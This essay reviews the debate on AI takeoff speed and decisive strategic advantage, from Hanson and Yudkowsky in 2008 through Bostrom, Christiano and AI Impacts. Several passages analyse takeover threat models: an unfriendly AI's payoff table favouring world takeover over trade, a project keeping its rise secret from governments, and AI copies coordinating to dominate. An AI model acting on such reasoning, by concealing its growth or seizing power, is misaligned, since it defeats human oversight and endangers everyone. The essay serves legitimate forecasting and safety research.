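Hanson replied on 6 December in *Shared AI Wins* that almost every new technology first appears in a "dizzying variety" of styles and later settles on one that seems obvious in hindsight. Steam cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, for example, once looked like serious possibilities. Technologies that people have only imagined vary the most, so he was not surprised that the designs at AI conferences had nothing in common. He argued that once people build real products, they learn what works and benefit from using what others use. Competitors then work on smaller variations, and those who keep odd standards usually become marginal.

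He thought academic habits exaggerated the variety, since researchers gain more from writing papers than from making their systems compatible. Commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources. He had earlier praised Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of common-sense knowledge, and said its whole point was that AI researchers neglect sharing. He did not claim that Cyc itself would be the starting point, but he was sure that AI would need a great deal of content, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that use common standards to build up content together.

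Hanson's argument depends on timing, which he did not discuss in the post. Standards form after a technology is in commercial use, when many customers and developers gain from compatibility. If one project took off while designs still varied as much as they did in 2008, there would be no standards to share. His argument therefore requires AI to be useful and widely sold for some time before any system can strongly improve itself, while Yudkowsky's requires strong self-improvement to come first.

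In the comments, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed how much an AI would have to inherit. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson said that it does, but that it also has a good design, much inherited information about which patterns to expect, and parents who direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI in much the same way, but with substantially less built in. Hanson answered that AI developers would still need a way to pass on "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

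*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* evaluates both men's predictions using only the collected debate, to avoid choosing examples that favor either side. Large language models do not fit neatly with either man's view, because they combine a fairly general learning method with an enormous amount of human writing.

### Architecture and content

On 7 December, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson traced the dispute about locality to a disagreement over what makes a mind capable. He called a system's small, separable features its content, and its most important and least separable features its architecture. In a word processor, for instance, a new font would be content and the way the program represents a document would be architecture. If AIs get better mainly by adding content, and developers use common architectures, every developer can use what others add. The whole AI industry might grow very quickly, but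 he found it hard to imagine one project getting vastly ahead of the rest.

If architecture matters most, a project could get ahead by having a few insights that others lack. Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each making the system twice as effective, just enough to let the project find the next. Together they would improve the system about a millionfold, which he considered "nowhere near enough". A few days later he guessed that going from an unimportant AI to one that could take over the world would take more than twenty factors of ten, measured by something like economic output. At one doubling per insight, that would require at least 66 insights.

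Yudkowsky answered that twenty factors of ten in a week did not sound right, except at the very end, when the AI already had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before an AI reached its critical point, then two to six factors of ten of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Two to six factors of ten is about 7 to 20 doublings, so by his estimate Hanson's twenty insights might be enough. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because Hanson was counting total capacity to get things done and thought that an AI would have to outweigh billions of people. Still, part of their apparent disagreement about how many insights were available was really about how many were necessary.

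Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had good evidence on how many architectural insights were available. Hanson, who had worked for nine years as a computer researcher, said he had seen endless rearrangements of a few architectural ideas in systems that had too little content. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not knowledge of them, and that it comes mostly from architecture, which comes mostly from deep insights. His example was Bayes nets, which represent what causes what and let a program reason about it from evidence. He thought a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large supply of electronic data, could provide all the content a well-designed mind needed.

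He also pointed to the brain's many visible flaws. Scientists spend most of their effort on red herrings, on silly ideas they refuse to give up, and on things like going to the bathroom, and he thought correcting this would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. Hanson said he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy with no idea how to make a car. Flaws in the brain show that something better is possible, but not how hard it is to find or whether the improvement would be architecture or content. Yudkowsky had himself separated the question of whether compact insights exist from how soon a group of a given size would find them, and his evidence was mostly about the first.

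Yudkowsky's view of architecture also creates a problem for his view of leakage. Deep insights make a lead large, but they are compact enough for an employee to carry to another team. A huge collection of small pieces of content is harder to steal and easier to trade. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires either that the insights stay secret or that the project works through the whole series before rivals can use the early ones. Hanson's scenario can still hold with some secrecy, because no single secret in it is worth very much.

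### Whether a leader would want to share

Besides arguing about whether competitors could share improvements, the debaters argued about whether a leader would choose to. Yudkowsky had described a state that was the first to develop researchers on a chip, with a lead of only one day. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, these researchers might be running a hundred thousand times faster than people after one hour and a million times faster after two. The state could publish its methods so that everyone else could join in, but it would then have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick for running such researchers ten times faster than its own. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood such a situation would leave a private firm in charge.

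Hanson answered on 29 November with *Total Tech Wars*. By his definition, a total war exists when a substantial group believes that the other side is committed to total victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side can gain only what the other loses. Such a group refuses to cooperate, tolerates little dissent and puts everything into growing and fighting. It may not fire a shot for a long time, because its best strategy may be to grow quietly and turn its resources into military power at the end. Because this belief is enough to start a total war, people can cause one by expecting it. He thought people could see any large new technology as a total war, but that it would be far better if they did not. He added that most conflicts in our society take place under a system of peace and property in which the winners rarely do much harm to anyone else.

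He accepted that a new technology could give one group a large lead. He expected brain emulations, programs that copy a scanned human brain, and thought they could arrive gradually if scanning and modelling were ready before computers became cheap. Emulations would then replace human workers slowly as the cost of computing fell. But if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when computers were already far cheaper than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth, and it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage if it believed it was in a total war. His warning was about how people would use such a lead. He added that governments tend to overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead, and that they had wasted a great deal of money on races as a result.

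Yudkowsky objected to the phrase, which he found inflammatory, and preferred "winner-take-all". He also thought that Hanson had the cause wrong, because whether a technology is winner-take-all depends mostly on the technology itself. He described three kinds of technological landscape:

- On a smooth landscape, no participant can take everything, even if nobody shares.
- On a steep landscape, one participant pulls ahead through compound interest if nobody shares. If everyone shares, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate.
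- On a landscape with upward cliffs, or where progress is naturally hard to share, participants may share everything they have found so far and one of them may still make the next discovery and be able to take over. A participant could also leave the arrangement and build up private advantages while watching what everyone else publishes.

On the steep landscape, one of ten projects that start out equal might improve by 12% a month while the other nine improve by 10%. If nobody shares, the faster project is about 24% ahead of each rival after a year, and after about ten years it exceeds the other nine combined. If they pool their improvements, no gap opens. Each project's decision whether to share therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. Yudkowsky agreed that a race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but only in this case. He thought nanotechnology was probably on a steep landscape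 but that AI was on one with cliffs.

That makes his case depend largely on the earlier arguments about self-improvement and trade, which are his reasons for thinking that AI has cliffs. Hanson replied that anything can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way, so the claim that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology needed a "damn good additional argument". He accepted that considerations about the landscape might provide one, but he had not seen it yet.

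Yudkowsky offered a payoff table for an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive first-mover advantage. Sharing its technology and trading would be worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe would be worth 1,000, so he thought it would obviously take over. Hanson answered that if "unfriendly" meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, of course it would fight, but that Yudkowsky had not defined the word.

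With these illustrative numbers, an AI that would get nothing if it failed should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If it would lose 1,000 units by failing, perhaps because others would destroy it, it should try only when its chance is just over 50%. Yudkowsky's AI faces neither risk because he assumed that it started with a decisive advantage. The table therefore shows what a leader would do with such an advantage, but is not evidence that anyone would get one. It also assumes that the AI values a thousand units a hundred times as much as ten. Hanson listed risk aversion among the reasons people cooperate on a large scale, and a leader satisfied with the first ten units would have little reason to gamble.

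Yudkowsky mentioned possible remedies that would have to be in place before anyone reached a cliff, such as binding agreements that the parties enforce by inspecting one another's source code or monitoring continuously. Like Bostrom, he thought a singleton could be good or bad, but he was more afraid of a future without one, in which many powers spend most of their resources on attack and defence. When he asked what Hanson would do if large local jumps were real, Hanson first said he would fight for whoever most shared his values. He later said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition on those assumptions.

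Hanson stood by the word "war". He wrote that if a project announces that its AI will take over the world, most people will feel it has declared war on them, however kind its intentions. Yudkowsky answered that he had not stabbed anyone, and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson compared the project to a person who steps on an ant. The person may not be trying very hard, but to the ant it might seem like total war. If the person announces the plan and has badly underestimated how well the ant can respond, the person is in trouble. Hanson's objection is strongest if takeovers are difficult. If they are easy, an announcement still frightens people, but they can do little about it.

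### Keeping a rise secret

Secrecy mattered in Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange about a two-year takeoff because of how frightened outsiders might react. In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson had already described Yudkowsky's fear as an AI that grows from unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, with no moment when it is visible but still weak enough that others "might just nuke it". A two-year rise would have many such moments. An AI that improves a millionfold over two years at a steady exponential rate would be a thousand times better after the first year. Others could easily notice it by then if it did anything in the outside world, and it would still be a thousand times weaker than at the end.

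Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secure for that long but gave no example of one that had. Secrecy would be easiest for a project that outsiders did not take seriously. Hanson thought most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger, and that if they agreed, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. It would therefore become harder for any project to rise unnoticed as Yudkowsky persuaded more people.

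The barriers that Yudkowsky had described between AIs of different designs protect a project from being copied, because they make it hard for a rival to use what it learns. But a government that wants to stop the project only has to find out that it exists and where its computers are.

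## The length of lead a project would need, 2013 to 2017

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast an AI might improve and whether rivals could copy it, but neither worked out how large a lead a project would need to gain a decisive advantage. A week's lead could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what happens during that week. Yudkowsky addressed the size of the lead in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 paper that closes the book of their debate, and Bostrom treated it more fully a year later in *Superintelligence*.

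### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's paper is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much a mind gains by putting its own work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for itself. He used k, the multiplication factor from Fermi's pile, for the size of the return, and described a different future for each of three ranges of k.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that work w yields an improvement of only log(w). With 1,000 units of work, the first round yields about 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 and reinvesting yields 6.915, and a third round adds almost nothing. On this assumption, people could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AIs join the economy gradually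 and growth speeds up, but no single AI does more than a tiny part of the world's research. This is close to Hanson's forecast. If k is well above 1, an AI can reinvest its gains at once by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power, without waiting for a new chip factory.

Compound growth alone doesn't make one party pull away from the others, and Yudkowsky used two comparisons to explain why. China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, even though Australia had more knowledge to build on, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. But the ancestors of humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

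He then sketched two extremes. In the most local takeoff, a few projects publish little, and the first to push k above 1 does so with an algorithm that nobody else has. Growth is fastest near the end, so a rival that was only seven days behind ends up far behind, and the leader can shut it down or confine it. In the most global takeoff, there are many similar AIs, and each gains more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, just as a novelist gains more by selling a book to thousands of readers. By the time anyone in this scenario can solve 90% of a hard scientific problem, someone else can already solve 88% of it.

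Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected large returns, and sufficiently large returns outweigh every other factor. His example, which even he found implausible, was a trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds. A competitor would have to find the same trick in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. But he had also moved towards Hanson's view, and thought the global extreme was "not completely unthinkable", because chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code and because of Hanson's argument about standards. He added that the balance might be close enough for policy to decide it, for instance if somebody gave a well-intentioned project enough money and talent to stay in front.

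### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Seven days and five seconds were illustrations. Estimating how long a lead has to be requires some idea of how an AI's ability would grow, and Bostrom offered a general formula:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by skill. It can come from the project's staff, from the outside world whose tools and ideas the project uses, or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so the higher it is, the more effort each further gain takes. Bostrom called the point after which the system contributes most of the effort to improve itself the "crossover".

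Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply, first because a promising project would attract people and money, and then because the system would pass the crossover. He also thought recalcitrance might be low at about human level. There might already be far more computers than the first such system needed, and the system could read a huge stock of existing writing. But each of these gains can happen only once, and a project with a government-sized budget might well use up both before the takeoff began.

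The formula is almost a definition. Bostrom gave no way to measure intelligence as a number, so its two quantities could not be measured for a real system. It is still useful for working out what a guess about recalcitrance implies. If the system does all the work on itself, and its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, the formula gives the same kinds of curve as Yudkowsky's 2008 equations. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance is constant, linear if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls.

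### Takeoff length and past lags

Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on his book, summarises his view that the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. His examples included national programmes to build nuclear weapons and rockets. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, about four months before the United States launched its own. The first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth about ten months before the first American did. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about four years before the Soviet Union did.

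If a takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader in any of these races would have finished before its rival began, whereas over decades all the serious competitors would be going through it together. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the result depends on how far the rival lags behind. The table shows the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's at the moment the leader finishes, assuming that ability grows a millionfold during the takeoff at a steady exponential rate and that the rival follows the same path after a delay.

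| Length of takeoff | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 10 months behind | Rival 4 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 year | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 years | 1.3 | 1.8 | 16 |

Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, was more likely than one lasting decades. His expectation that the first project would probably win therefore depends on the upper rows. Hanson also expected a fast takeoff, though a worldwide one, so he could reject Bostrom's conclusion only by arguing that the delay would shrink along with the takeoff.

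The lead a project needs depends as much on the shape of the growth as on the length of the takeoff. In a one-year takeoff with a rival four months behind, the leader ends up 100 times as capable as the rival if recalcitrance is constant, as in the table. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and the leader is only 1.5 times as capable. If it falls in inverse proportion, the rival has only tripled its starting ability when the leader reaches a million times its own, so the leader is more than 300,000 times as capable. This is why KatjaGrace could report Bostrom as saying that a project might win decisively even if its rival had already begun its own takeoff.

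The historical lags are an unreliable guide to AI, however. They come from a few very large state programmes, and a software project might be easier to reproduce than a rocket. The Soviet Union also took four years to match the American bomb even though its spies had obtained details of it. KatjaGrace suggested measuring the gaps between modern software projects, and asked whether engineers kept those gaps short by talking to one another or changing jobs. In 2014 this was a proposal for research, and Bostrom had no such figures for AI.

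### How rivals could close the gap

Ideas spread, and copying is usually easier than inventing, so Bostrom expected imitation to narrow many leads. But he thought that even a follower that watched the leader closely might not catch up, since it could need months to change its approach. One member of the reading group objected that a government with access to the leader's code could run it, or assign a team to work out how it operated. Another replied that the follower might take time to accept that its own approach would lose, and that code written for one set of computers might not run well on another. A third doubted that Bostrom had meant access to code.

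A spying government that needs three months to switch methods would be too late in a takeoff lasting four weeks, but the delay would hardly matter in one lasting twenty years. Theft can therefore prevent a single project from dominating only if the takeoff is slow enough for the thief to catch up.

Governments can also end a project's lead by taking the project over. Bostrom thought large powers would want to monitor or control AI projects if they expected an intelligence explosion. A project with thousands of staff would be easy to find, but a small one that planned for secrecy from the start might escape notice. Officials might also fail to recognise the danger, particularly if companies and academics had reasons to play it down. A small project is more plausible if most of the necessary insights are public and a few people can add the last ones. In that case, open publication by the rest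 of the field would help a hidden latecomer as well as the leader's known rivals.

An AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a decisive lead. Katja Grace pointed out that different owners might control different copies, as happens with most technologies. If a company sold its AI to offices and ministries around the world, its customers would still use it for their own purposes. To dominate, the copies would have to act together, which might be easier for an AI than for a human organisation. Bostrom expected that an AI could solve the loyalty problems that limit human groups, whose members can defect, resign or talk to a rival.

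### The American nuclear monopoly

Even if one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, it might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to rule the world with them. It proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international organisation linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because communist countries were a minority in the United Nations and expected to be outvoted. Bostrom used this episode to ask whether an AI would be equally restrained.

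He thought it probably would not. His first reason was that states and people are averse to risk, because each additional gain usually means less to them than the one before. In an example from a member of the reading group, the United States would almost certainly have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of dominating the world and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI might instead value resources in proportion to their amount. If it controlled a thousandth of the world, an even chance of controlling all of it would be worth 500 times what it already had, so it would take the bet.

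People also follow moral rules that forbid some profitable actions, and leaders need soldiers, officials and often voters to go along with them. An AI might have no such rules, and it could carry out a plan with copies of itself that shared its goals. In his 2008 payoff table, Yudkowsky assumed that an unfriendly AI would value the universe far more than a share in trade. Bostrom explained why such an AI might be unlike the governments people usually generalise from, although his argument depends on what the AI wants.

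The example is weaker evidence that four years is enough, since the United States may never have had the power it declined to use. One reader noted that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities to atomic bombs would have crippled it. The bombs of that period were also few and yielded about 20 kilotons each. KatjaGrace allowed that the United States might plausibly have dominated the world by attacking early, but noted that it was already a large part of the world and that a small group would have found this much harder. So a four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon of its time, held by the richest country, was at best a borderline case of decisive strategic advantage. An AI project would need a lead that was much larger or covered many more kinds of ability.

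### Why one project would grow faster

Hanson replied to Bostrom on his blog in 2014. As in 2008, he accepted much faster growth but not that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take over the world within weeks.

Hanson pointed to a chart in which Bostrom plotted an AI's ability against time. The AI's line climbs steeply past the level of one human and then past that of the whole civilisation, and both of those levels are flat. Hanson concluded that the project must be sharing nothing and that software sold elsewhere must be hardly improving. He objected that the rest of the world would also be trying to improve software as fast as it could, and that better tools would help developers outside the project make better tools, just as they would inside it. A project that kept its gains to itself to prevent this would lose its income from sales.

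Hanson thought that intelligence was a name for being good at many tasks, each of which uses many specialised modules. A system much better than everyone else at innovation in general would therefore need thousands of better modules, far more than he thought a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and involved iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

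Bostrom's formula allows a rough check of this objection. At the crossover, by definition, the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. A rival with a similar system and no help from AI would improve half as fast as the leader if it could use all of that outside work. The leader could therefore leave the rival behind only after the crossover, and only if its AI's contribution kept growing faster than the outside work that rivals share. Katja Grace similarly observed that if most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar rate.

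*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes the requirement more exact by stating that a self-improving AI will outgrow its rivals only if self-improvement is the fastest way to make progress, not just a fast one. A lab whose AI doubles its own efficiency every month gains no ground on other labs if they can buy or copy improvements that double their AIs' efficiency just as fast.

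A project's dependence on outsiders also limits how much it gains from any one ability. Sotala expressed this in *AI-Foom Debate Summary* with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *f* of a group's performance depends on one ability, and that ability becomes *n* times better, the group's overall performance improves by a factor of 1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]. Suppose AI makes a project's research a thousand times faster. If research is half of what the project needs, and the rest is work such as manufacturing and waiting for deliveries, the project becomes only about twice as productive. If research is 99%, it becomes about 91 times as productive.

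In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion project, which he noted was still only a modest share of a world economy then producing about $80 trillion a year. With a thousandfold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. By Amdahl's law, however good the AI, a 10,000-fold gain is possible only if at least 99.99% of what the team needs is work that AI can speed up.

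One reader answered that a project could defeat the main armies or steal what others made instead of outproducing the world. Christiano replied that the project would then have to be better at theft and war than everyone else, and that he thought AI was more naturally suited to production. He expected governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets long before the firm seized theirs. He accepted, though, that if AI research quickly went from a minor activity to the most valuable one on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely but agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid change, especially a surprising one, could give somebody a decisive advantage.

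Hanson again made an exception for brain emulation, since an emulation that almost works is nearly useless. His objection is strongest against a small, isolated software project and a takeoff of weeks. It is weaker against a company that employs a large share of the world's best AI researchers and owns much of the relevant computing power, since it starts with far more than a tiny fraction of the effort. He also guessed that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow, but his argument about relative growth doesn't depend on that guess.

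Hanson also did not dispute Bostrom's conditional claim that a project would finish alone if its takeoff were much shorter than its rivals' delay. They disagreed about the delay. Bostrom estimated it from past races, while Hanson thought the same feedback that sped up the leader would speed up its rivals.

### Openness as a choice

Both accounts treated the delay mostly as something that happened to competitors, but Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treated it partly as something developers choose. By openness he meant promptly releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He saw it as a matter of degree along several dimensions, and noted that even the most open laboratory could go further by installing webcams that let outsiders watch its meetings.

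At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, and staff and interns carried ideas between companies. Bostrom attributed this partly to researchers' wish to publish, which lets them show their skill to future employers. This matters most to talented people early in their careers, so a company that insists on secrecy may struggle to hire them. A project that hoards its ideas therefore loses some of the talent it would need to stay ahead, as well as the sales that Hanson had mentioned.

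Publishing an idea doesn't eliminate its originator's lead. Others need time to copy the idea and make it work, and until they do, the originator has an effective monopoly. They also need skills to use what they read, which is one reason companies do original research instead of waiting for others to publish. Bostrom thought that a single developer becoming more open would plausibly speed up AI progress. He was less sure about a rule requiring openness from everyone, because it would reduce wasteful duplication but might also remove some of the profits that pay for research.

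His main worry was that openness about source code and science, and perhaps about capabilities, could make competition so tight just before advanced AI arrives that any developer who paused for safety would lose. A leader twelve months ahead could use a safety method that delayed it by six months and still finish first. If publishing its research had cut the lead to three months, it would have to choose between using the method and winning. Competitors might then accept a greater risk of catastrophe to go faster.

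A shorter lead also makes it harder for a small group to take control, which was a common reason for favouring openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered the fear of concentrated power justified. Bostrom agreed that openness might reduce the chance of a monopoly over the benefits of AI, but thought that its other political effects could be worse. In his terms, a lead also gives its holder time, which can be used for caution or for getting further ahead.

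He recommended openness about what helps competitors least. Developers could publish their safety techniques and goals, and let outsiders contribute to safety work and oversee their plans, while keeping other research private. Safety work is hard to separate from other research when a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

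## Sudden jumps or gradual gains, 2017 to 2024

A developer that hides its research gains little on its rivals if each hidden advance is small. Suppose AI has to become a hundred times better at some task. If the improvement comes in 100 equal steps, each improves performance by about 4.7%, and a developer three steps ahead of its nearest rival is only about 15% better. If it comes in two tenfold steps, a developer one step ahead is ten times better. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few big improvements account for most of it. After talking to him, Bergal reported in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (2019) that lumpiness particularly interested him. In 2008 Hanson had expected many small steps, but in October 2017 Yudkowsky thought he had seen a large one.

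### AlphaGo Zero

That month DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The earlier AlphaGo had trained on games between human experts and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It became superhuman within three days and was stronger than every earlier version.

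Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture, so that a newcomer with a clever design would still have much to learn. But DeepMind's program did better without any of the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson had also expected AI projects to depend on components from many other firms, but AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's private skill at making known ideas work, or both.

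The speed of progress in Go impressed Yudkowsky most. In about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and none of them had rewritten its own design. He said he would have lost money betting against it, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise alone, so someone on Hanson's side could argue that the real world contains facts that can be learned only through long experience. He asked Hanson's side to write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

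Hanson replied that one game was the wrong test. He still doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. He argued that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or making predictions with linear regression, and that all of them together had not come close to human-level AI. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He wrote that programmers solve most practical problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and that their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He accepted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

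A commenter on the reply pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination. Earlier game programs contained a lot of game-specific knowledge, and DeepMind had improved its program by removing such knowledge. If developers could keep doing this at higher and higher levels, Hanson's argument would have less and less complexity to rest on. Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would move him away from Hanson's view.

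Part of that record now exists. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. A simple, off-the-shelf design with a huge amount of computing power beat many specialised programs at their own tasks. This supports Yudkowsky's point about simplicity, but a simple design is also easy to copy. If the design really is off the shelf, rivals need only the computing power, which they can buy.

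### Hanson on lumpiness

Hanson returned to the subject in 2018, comparing AlphaGo Zero to a very large earthquake. One such earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. How much one event should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was on each view. If a result like AlphaGo Zero was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, someone who favoured Hanson's view ten to one should move to five to one, and to two and a half to one after a second such result.

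Hanson also proposed a test that did not require waiting for the next surprise. Bigger advances collect more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citation counts. Researchers had found that citation counts in most fields follow almost the same curve after dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its papers should depart from that curve, and Hanson expected that they would not. He conceded that the test could miss lumpy progress, because citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field and not its size. The top paper would then collect the same share of citations whether it was slightly or vastly better than the next one.

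A reader raised a different problem, using the atomic bomb as an example. The bomb took many small improvements, none of which could produce a nuclear explosion alone, but together they raised the yield from zero to about 20 kilotons. Steady research can therefore produce a sudden change in what its owner can do. Citations are also a flawed measure here because they miss discoveries that companies keep secret.

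In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson turned from lumpy innovations to lumpy tasks in response to a report by Eric Drexler. Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, such as translating, planning or testing software, with separate firms supplying many of them. No service would need goals broad enough to lead it to try to take over the world, and improving a service would itself be a separate service. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that systems trained as a whole usually outperform systems assembled from parts. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power, and unified agents to overtake them later.

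Hanson thought people who feared one giant AI were repeating an old mistake about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. Economists have since found that it usually pays a firm to make something itself, instead of buying it, when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions or when a contract would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

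The general-purpose language models that companies have sold since then are closer to Shah's expectation, because one model can translate, write software and answer questions about law. But several competing firms sell such models. Combining many tasks in one system does not by itself produce a single dominant owner. Smartphones combined the camera, the map and the telephone, and many companies still make them.

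In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, Hanson also named evidence that would change his mind. He would pay attention to big innovations that greatly improved a whole system's performance, and in particular to important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress. He still thought human-level AI was a century or several centuries away, and Bergal suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI.

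### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano made the most influential case for gradual progress in *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay of February 2018. He thought that people who expected a fast takeoff and those who expected a slow one disagreed mostly about the period before very powerful AI exists. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

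World output grows by about 3% a year. Doubling it in four years requires 19% annual growth, and doubling it in one year requires 100%. The takeoff is slow if growth climbs through 19% for a few years on its way to 100%, and fast if it jumps straight from 3% to 100%. Even the slow version is extremely quick by ordinary standards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, compares Christiano's test with Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Many takeoffs that Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

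Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because a worse version is easier to build. The slightly worse AI would affect the world almost as much. He expected AI that could produce something like 50% annual growth to come years before AI that could produce 100%. In his view, the world would already be full of "merely very powerful" systems by the time the most powerful ones arrived.

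He used the same reasoning against most arguments for a jump. He doubted that AI would improve suddenly once it started improving itself, because a worse AI would already have been doing so more slowly. He also doubted that greatly enlarging a trained model would cause a jump, because someone would have enlarged a worse model first. He thought nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to gradual progress in the history of technology, and said he would be fairly convinced if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as those that applied to the bomb. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

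Christiano's reasoning implies that a single winner is less likely, because an advantage depends on what everyone else has. He wrote that even an AI well short of the most powerful kind would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. On his view, though, rivals would have strong AI of their own by the time such a system arrived. If an AI makes its owner 100 times as capable as someone with no AI, and rivals' AI makes them 50 times as capable, the owner is only twice as capable as the rivals.

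However, the second half of that example does not follow from the test, which measures only how smoothly total output grows and not how widely it is shared. One company could produce the whole increase in a four-year doubling of world output and end up with half of the total, and the takeoff would still be slow. Christiano's conclusion also requires that rivals own the slightly worse systems, a claim Kokotajlo disputed in 2019.

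### Jumps in past technology

Christiano relied on a general impression that technology improves smoothly. AI Impacts spent several years checking this, and Grace (2020) summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The group measured the size of a jump in years. If a record had been rising by one metre a year and somebody beat the expected value by 50 metres, that was a discontinuity of 50 years. For exponential trends, the group made the same calculation with percentage growth.

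AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, many from answers to questions it had posted online, and investigated a few dozen trends (Grace gives both 37 and 38). It found ten events that clearly jumped more than a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend and five that clearly jumped between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from the trend by ten years or more, but the earlier data were too unclear to make the departures remarkable.

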